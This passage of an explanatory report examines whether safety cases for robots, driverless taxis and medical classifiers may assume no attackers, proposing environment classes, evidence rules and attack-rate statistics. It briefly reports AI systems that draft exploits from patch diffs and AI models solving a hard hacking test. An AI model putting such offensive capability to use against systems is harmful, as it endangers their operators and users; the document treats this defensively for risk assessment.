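Their explanation is that a new exploit has a large fixed cost, while an old one costs almost nothing to keep using. Suppose a new exploit would reach 5,000 extra computers worth 50 cents each. If it costs $10,000 to develop, the attacker is better off waiting until enough owners have patched their computers against the old one. The reward in the model doesn't have to be money, so people who attack for status on a hacker forum may also avoid unnecessary work.

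On this account, mass attackers should use only one exploit for each version of a program, and they generally did. The exception was Internet Explorer 7, where they exploited two weaknesses made public 98 days apart. The published code for the second exploit was essentially the first with different variable names. Attackers didn't wait when a new exploit took almost no work, as the theory predicts, so automation that makes exploits easy to write could have the same effect. This is only one case, though, and the researchers found the explanation after seeing the result.

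Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that the traditional model of an all-powerful attacker applies again as the cost of a new exploit approaches zero. They collected their data in 2013, when an expert needed a long time to develop an exploit. The system that Google's analysts describe automates this work by comparing a program's code before and after a fix, inferring what was wrong and drafting an exploit. In the illustrative example, if development costs $100 instead of $10,000, the attacker should start immediately.

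Code that is easy to produce doesn't always work, though. After the developers of the PHP programming language fixed two weaknesses on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most didn't work. Otto also reports that in August attackers exploited 22 weaknesses that the software's makers didn't know about, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. One month isn't enough to establish a trend, and the count doesn't separate attackers who used AI from those who didn't.

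Some attackers had sped up before AI could explain it. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average time from the release of a fix to the first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 7 days in 2025, so on average attacks began a week before the fix was released. This figure doesn't contradict the earlier study, because it measures when the first attacker, often a spy or a specialist, uses a weakness, not how long most criminals take to follow.

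Attackers still seem to prefer easy, familiar weaknesses when they automate their work, since NCSC finds AI tools exploiting these. But it is probably no longer safe to assume that they will neglect other weaknesses for years, at least in software that strangers can reach over the internet. Allodi and colleagues suggested that blocking the one exploit in common use might protect a system better than updating it, which would be risky advice against a tool that tries every known weakness in turn. People who attack by hand still have to make an effort each time, so their laziness continues to protect the mall robot.

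### Which changes give warning

Falling attack costs are among the best warnings because they affect everybody and leave public traces. Allodi found that when the price of an exploit doubled, the odds that criminals would use it on a large scale halved. If that relationship held across a hundredfold fall in price, a 1% chance of large-scale use would become about 50%. The data cover only a few dozen packages in one market, and the relationship may not be causal, but it suggests that a developer can learn something from prices before any attack.

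In 2026, there were warning signs a few months before attacks increased. In June, an alliance of intelligence agencies from five English-speaking countries warned that AI would soon transform attacks, and software makers then issued fixes at record rates. As late as 3 November, experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later, NCSC reported a rise that had begun in September. An operator who waited for the attack figures would have learned of the rise about two months after it began.

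On 1 December, NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks after two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the institute had not planted a weakness for the models to find. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, NCSC considers a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. An assessment of internet-connected software therefore stays useful for about a year at present, and the next one may not last longer.

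An operator can foresee some of the other changes because it makes them itself. The table separates these from changes that may remain hidden.

| Change | What the operator can watch for | What may show only after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| The system controls something valuable | A plan to let its output release money or settle a claim | A customer who starts relying on the output without telling anyone |
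| Attacking becomes cheaper | Falling prices, more free tools, published tests of AI models | A method that its inventor keeps private |
| More people can reach the system | A new site, connection or group of users | A forgotten key that a stranger finds first |
| The system becomes a symbol | Launches, votes, strikes and planned protests | Which machine a crowd chooses, and when |

Operators get the least reliable warning when a system is attacked for what it symbolizes. For example, a taxi company has little reason to follow a dispute about immigration until somebody sets fire to a taxi over it.

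Attacks on software are harder to notice. In 48% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the organisation first learned of the intrusion from an outsider. Kutscher adds that some intruders remained inside for nearly 400 days, while companies commonly delete their logs after 90. A hospital that had such an intruder and deleted its logs after 90 days would have no record of about the first 310 days, and its safety case might describe that period as free of attacks.

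## How a safety case can classify environments and check the class

An assessor needs a way to check a claim that a hospital had no attacks last year. The assumption that a system has no attackers needs the same kind of check, because a developer can easily word it so that no evidence could contradict it. If a safety case says that a mall robot faces "no credible attacker" and children then cover its camera, the developer can reply that children are not credible attackers.

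### An assumption that an assessor could find false

The developer could instead write: "In this mall, there will be fewer than one incident per 1,000 operating hours in which someone covers a sensor, strikes the robot or blocks it for 30 seconds after it has asked to pass." An assessor can check this against a count of incidents. Because the statement sets a rate, it takes a run of incidents, not just one, to refute it.

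The developer should also state in the safety case how staff will look for such acts, when the assumption expires, and what keeps people safe if the assumption is false. That last protection matters most because the assessor can test it before anybody attacks. If the developer says that the robot stops when its camera goes dark, the assessor can cover the camera and check whether the robot stops.

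### What current methods offer

Several published methods have room for such an assumption, but none of them appears to have a class for environments without attackers.

SACE, a method from the University of York, requires developers to write down their assumptions about where, when and in what conditions a system will operate, and then to validate them (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*). The description must include any difference that affects safety. For example, "walls" is too vague for an office robot because some sensors can't detect translucent ones, and "people" is too vague for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety. By the same reasoning, a developer should list people who want to stop the bus separately from people who are merely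 in its way, but the guidance on this step doesn't mention people who want to stop it.

Developers using SACE then analyse each decision the system makes. A robot that detects an object in its path can carry on, slow down, go round it or stop and wait. Hawkins and colleagues note that waiting may itself cause an obstruction. An analyst considering attackers would add that somebody may have put the object there to make the robot wait. SACE covers only the work before deployment, so developers need another method to keep the description up to date afterwards.

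UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is a safety standard for driverless vehicles from the American standards body UL. It covers physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor, but leaves out most of information security. It therefore helps address the case of a person who steps in front of a driverless taxi to make it brake, which neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/SAE 21434 seems to cover.

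The standard also lets a developer exclude a condition from the operational design domain, but the developer must then argue that the exclusion doesn't create an unacceptable risk. In an example from UL (2023), a vehicle that isn't meant to drive in snow may still encounter unforecast snow. The developer therefore argues in the safety case that the vehicle can end its trip by stopping in its lane, and gives evidence that snow is rare enough where the vehicle operates for the occasional stop to be acceptable.

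A safety case could treat attackers the same way, with a measured rate and a tested response. But a response that works for snow may not work against an attacker. Stopping kept Sherman Watson's taxi in place while two men smashed its windows, so the developer has to find a response that doesn't help the attacker.

MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from a British consortium that writes guidelines for vehicle software, proposes a narrower claim. The claim covers intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse by the intended parties (the driver and passengers). It treats pedestrians as part of the physical environment, along with the weather. A pedestrian who misuses a taxi is therefore outside the claim unless the developer includes such people when describing the environment. Developers can do this because MISRA's definition of the environment includes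 social circumstances.

Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, show how a developer could monitor an assumption after deployment. They attach indicators to the claims in a driverless vehicle's safety case to detect situations in which a claim might be false despite the evidence supporting it. They accept that confidence is low at launch, for lack of data, and should grow with monitoring. If an indicator shows that a claim has failed, the company may have to ground its fleet while it finds out why. A count of attacks would be a good indicator, although the framework did not yet cover security when they published it.

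The BIG argument, which uses SACE for its claims about the whole system, treats attackers as part of the context. Habli and colleagues point out that a model that explains how to make a weapon causes that kind of harm only if someone has both an adversarial mindset and the resources to use the explanation. They call for closer links between safety and security assurance, but don't propose a way to classify environments by who might attack.

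Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that developers can't assume their description of an environment is complete or that the environment will stay the same. They would remove the limit to a defined environment from the definition of a safety case, and have the vehicle respond acceptably even in an environment it wasn't designed for. If they are right, a developer may still classify environments, but every class needs a fallback.

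It also matters when the developer writes the assumption. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise safety cases for the most capable AI models because developers tend to write them after development, to justify a release. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout development, not just because planes don't crash in tests. A developer who describes the environment only after finishing the product will be tempted to describe one that suits it. A developer who describes it at the start can still easily change the design, for example by choosing a softer bumper.

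### The coffee cup

Many systems already have a safety case that ignores attackers. Bandur, Lawford and colleagues at McMaster University devised a way to find the parts of such a safety case that an attacker could undermine. In *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities*, they tried it on a fast-food coffee cup, choosing a product without software to show that they were interested in every kind of malicious act, not just hacking.

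The original safety case argued that the cup was safe in its intended environment and uses, with supporting claims about its requirements, design, production and storage. It assumed the cup contained no toxic material, so that the analysis could focus on burns. The team worked down the argument level by level and marked each assumption or claim that might fail if somebody meant harm. They marked the assumption about toxic material at the top level, and then all four claims about storage.

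One of those claims was that the cups were safe in storage before a restaurant received them. It relied on keeping moisture, pressure and toxic substances away from the cups, printing instructions on the packages and checking the store every week. All three measures depend on people doing the right thing, so the team added claims that the operator restricts and monitors access to the store, protects the packages from tampering and vets everyone who can enter.

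The team rewrote the safety and security claims together, since adding security claims next to the safety claims would have duplicated work and made conflicts between them easier to miss. The new version refers to packages rather than individual cups, because a package can show signs of tampering. At least two people check the packages each week, and their names go into a record that nobody can alter.

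Bandur and colleagues don't fully accept that protection against accidents also protects well enough against malice. For example, a lid may be designed to prevent spills when somebody knocks the cup over, but a malicious person could damage the lid without the customer noticing.

The same exercise would be useful for the mall robot. "The robot detects people in its path" would get a mark, because somebody could make it false by putting a coat over the camera. "The motor cannot drive the robot faster than 1 metre per second" would not get a mark unless somebody could tamper with the motor. The more a safety case relies on unmarked claims, the less it depends on the no-attacker assumption.

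### Four questions and four classes

The McMaster exercise shows where an attacker could do damage, but not whether one is likely to turn up. To decide how much protection the marked claims need, a developer can ask four questions:

1. Who can reach the system or its inputs?
2. Who would gain from its failure, materially or otherwise?
3. What is the worst that a single hostile act could cause?
4. Would the operator identify the person who did it?

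The classification below combines the methods above with the evidence about robots, taxis and software. It isn't an established standard, and nobody has yet tested it in practice.

Testers can check the answer about access by trying to get in, and the answer about harm by trying the worst acts they can think of. The answer about gain is much harder to check, because analysts who find no beneficiary may have overlooked one. Finding a beneficiary should therefore move a system into a stricter class, but finding none should never be enough to move it into a looser one. Identification helps only if it deters the attacker, which it didn't with Carolyn Marvin or the journalists with the vending machine.

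A system is *low-harm* if tests show that no single hostile act is likely to cause serious harm, regardless of who can reach it. A system that could cause serious harm is *closed* if only people on a complete list can reach it, none of them has a known reason to attack, and the operator could identify and punish anyone who did. Such a system is *exposed* if strangers can reach it, nobody is known to have a continuing reason to attack it, and the operator has evidence of how often attacks happen. Every other system is *hostile*, including any whose developer lacks the evidence for another class.

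| Class | What the safety case may assume | Evidence required | What would overturn it | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-harm | Attacks happen but do no serious harm | Tests of the worst acts, some of them chosen by outsiders | A serious injury, or a new site with new dangers | Stop the system and withdraw it |
| Closed | Nobody will attack before the next review | A list of everyone with access, attempts by testers to get in, and searches of stored inputs | Confirmed tampering, access by somebody not on the list, or a new beneficiary | Have a person check every output before anyone acts on it |
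| Exposed | Attacks stay below a stated rate | Counts from similar places, including how many people attacked and what share of attacks staff noticed | A count too high for the stated rate, or a persistent attacker | Use a rehearsed response that protects people, and leave the area if attacks continue |
| Hostile | Somebody is always trying | Attacks by skilled testers with a stated amount of time and equipment | A harmful attack within those limits | Switch off the affected function |

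A safety case can assume that nobody will attack only if the environment is in the closed class. For the low-harm class it doesn't need that assumption, for the exposed class it uses a rate of attacks instead, and for the hostile class it can't make the assumption.

The next table applies the questions to the three systems.

| | X-ray classifier | Mall robot | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reach it | Hospital staff and the supplier, and patients in a small way | Any shopper | Anyone on the street |
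| Who gains | Nobody known, while it only assists a radiologist | Children who enjoy the reaction | Protesters and perhaps rival drivers |
| Worst single act | A missed tumour | A broken hip, or worse if the robot falls from a balcony | A death |
| Would the operator identify the person? | Probably, if it keeps the images and access logs | Perhaps, but a child may face no penalty | Sometimes |
| Class | Closed | Exposed, or low-harm after changes | Exposed in most cities, hostile in Denver |
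| Fallback | A radiologist reads every image by a deadline | The robot stops and staff collect it | The taxi drives away if it has a clear path, and remote staff call the police |

The mall robot's class depends partly on its design. If it stays away from balconies, stops when its camera goes dark, and has a bumper that cuts the motor, its developer can try to show that it is low-harm. Testers would also have to push it over, since a heavy robot could fall on a toddler.

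The hospital's fallback also limits the harm an attack can do. If a radiologist reads every image by a deadline, fooling the classifier may only delay a diagnosis. An attack can again cause a missed tumour if the hospital lets the classifier clear images that no radiologist will read.

The safety case needs to classify each city where the taxi operates separately. Denver is hostile because somebody there keeps attacking taxis and the police haven't identified him. That doesn't make Phoenix hostile, although a company that operates in both cities should check whether he has imitators.

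### How much a clean record proves

A developer who wants to put a system in the exposed class needs a rate, and a trial without attacks says less about the rate than it seems to. If attacks are independent and happen r times an hour on average, the chance of seeing none in n hours is

e^(−rn)

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, rn is then about 3, so

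upper limit ≈ 3/n

Suppose a company runs a robot for 2,000 hours without an attack. It can claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 1.5 attacks per 1,000 hours. A fleet of 100 robots that each work 3,000 hours a year would run for 300,000 hours a year, so the company couldn't rule out nearly 450 attacks a year. To show with the same confidence that the fleet would suffer fewer than one a year, the company would need 900,000 hours without an attack, which is three years' work for the whole fleet.

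By the same rule, one year without an attack at the hospital is consistent with a rate of up to three attacks a year, and ten such years with up to 0.3 a year. The hospital's case for the closed class therefore has to rest mainly on who can reach the images. Similarly, a taxi company that drives its first million miles in a new city without an attack can't rule out a rate of three attacks per million miles, which is 15 times the minimum national rate of 0.2.

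Clustering weakens even these limits, because a clean record limits the number of groups of attacks and not the number of attacks in each group. If a group contains g attacks on average and staff notice a share d of the groups, the limit on the attack rate becomes

3g/(nd)

If attacks come in groups of five and staff notice half the groups, the 2,000-hour trial is consistent with 4,500 attacks a year. The company can't estimate g from a trial without attacks, so it has to estimate it from experience elsewhere.

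Attacks also cluster by place. If children regularly attack robots in 1 mall in 10, a trial in one randomly chosen mall has a 90% chance of missing these attacks, however long it lasts. The company would have to run trials in 29 randomly chosen malls to have a 95% chance of including at least one where children attack robots. It would probably learn more from 70 hours in each of 29 malls than from 2,000 hours in one.

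A company can still support a claim about the rate of attacks if its record includes a few, but the record then has to be longer. The table shows how many hours of records the company would need to support the claim that attacks happen less than once per 1,000 hours, again assuming that attacks are independent.

| Attacks seen | Hours needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 |
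| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,750 |

A 2,000-hour trial is therefore too short to support this claim even if nobody attacks, but it could still refute the claim. If the true rate were one attack per 1,000 hours, fewer than 2% of such trials would have six or more attacks, so an assessor who saw six or more could reject the claim. With fewer attacks, the trial would neither support nor refute the claim, and the assessor should treat it as unsupported.

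### When to change the class

An operator should decide in advance what it will do if the count is too high. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) recommends looking for the root cause whenever an indicator for a driverless vehicle crosses its limit. The company may then need to adjust the assumption or the limit, restructure the argument, or revise the template it uses for other safety cases.

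All three could happen with the mall robot. If attacks rise because schools are on holiday, the operator may need a separate limit for holidays. If children have discovered that covering the camera stops the robot, the safety case needs a new claim about how the robot behaves while it is stuck. If the company's other models have the same weakness, the company should change the template. An assessor should be most suspicious of a change to the limit, because a company that raises its limit after every breach can never fail the check.

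Some changes should trigger a review before anybody attacks. They include the four ways an environment can acquire attackers, and any change that increases the harm the worst act could do, such as a higher top speed. Wagner and Carlan separate indicators that measure harm directly from those that help to predict it. For the mall robot, blocking may help to predict violence, since Yamada, Kanda and Tomita found that physical attacks tended to follow milder abuse. The operator should review the environment's class when more children start blocking the robot.

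Incidents should also lead to a review, even when nobody is hurt. According to ULSE's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*, the main updates in the third edition of UL 4600 include requirements for the safety case after an incident.

A system should move to a looser class more slowly than to a stricter one. The Denver man attacked about 2.5 times a week. If he continued at that rate and chose his days at random, the chance of two weeks without an attack would be less than 1%. But he could be away, or waiting for the publicity to die down. Waymo would have better grounds for moving to a looser class if the police identified him and he stopped.

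### What can replace the assumption

A developer who can't support the no-attacker assumption can reduce the risk in other ways. Restricting access makes an attempt less likely, hardening the model makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and limiting the consequences makes a successful attempt less likely to cause harm. Reducing any of these chances tenfold reduces the risk tenfold, but an assessor can check some of the reductions much more easily than others.

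Restricting access suits the X-ray classifier. An assessor can ask testers to try submitting an image without permission, and can compare the access list with the current staff. But restrictions don't stop a resentful radiographer, and they can lapse unnoticed when a supplier leaves a connection open. Taxi companies can restrict access only slightly, by choosing where and when to drive. Wagner and Carlan mention routes that avoid school zones and densely populated areas, but avoiding crowds also means missing many customers.

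Limiting consequences is the best replacement where the system can still do its job, because it works against attackers nobody predicted. Habli and colleagues describe a monitor that stops an AI component from sending sudden, large changes of direction to a drone's propellers. The monitor works the same way whether an attacker or an ordinary error caused the command, and it may reduce what the developer has to prove about the AI model. Monitors are less useful for image classifiers, because the right answer isn't known while the system is running, so the hospital needs a radiologist to judge the images.

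Hardening the model is the most difficult option to check, because testers who fail to fool the model may not have searched well enough. Hardening also doesn't stop a man from holding a taxi's bumper. It makes more sense for software such as Cylance's antivirus product, which had to accept files from strangers.

Feakins and colleagues describe the usual order in safety engineering, which is to eliminate a hazard where possible and otherwise make it less likely or less severe. The mall can eliminate the danger of a fall from the balcony by keeping the robot on the ground floor. A taxi company has no equally simple option because its cars have to share the street with strangers and travel fast enough to be useful, so it has to combine partial measures and keep counting attacks.

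### Whether developers would choose the cheap label

An obvious objection to this classification is that developers would choose whichever class costs them least. Koopman and Widen warn that people who mainly want to comply with a standard have a strong incentive to interpret its definitions in whatever way makes compliance cheapest. A developer could define an attack narrowly, run the trial in a quiet mall or leave the cleaning contractor off the access list. Classification would then become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that only confirms what the company wanted to do.

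Developers can already assume there is no attacker without telling anyone or spending anything. Under this classification, a system's environment is treated as hostile until the developer produces evidence for another class, and every class requires a working fallback before deployment. The developer of the mall robot can't claim the low-harm class without building the bumper and paying for the tests. Even a dishonest developer would have to make a specific claim that an outsider could check.

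The operator still has an incentive to cheat and holds most of the records, so an independent assessor should choose the trial sites and approve the definition of an attack before the trial starts. The assessor can also cover a few cameras without warning and see whether the incidents appear in the log. Bandur and colleagues suggest testing any claim that a list is complete by having independent experts look for something missing. For the hospital, the experts would look for people who can reach the images but aren't on the access list.

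Assessors may be lenient with companies that pay them, so they will probably approve some false labels. A written label would still be useful after an accident. Loba and colleagues expect courts to re-examine a manufacturer's safety argument in liability cases, and a company that had signed a false access list would find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen the attack.
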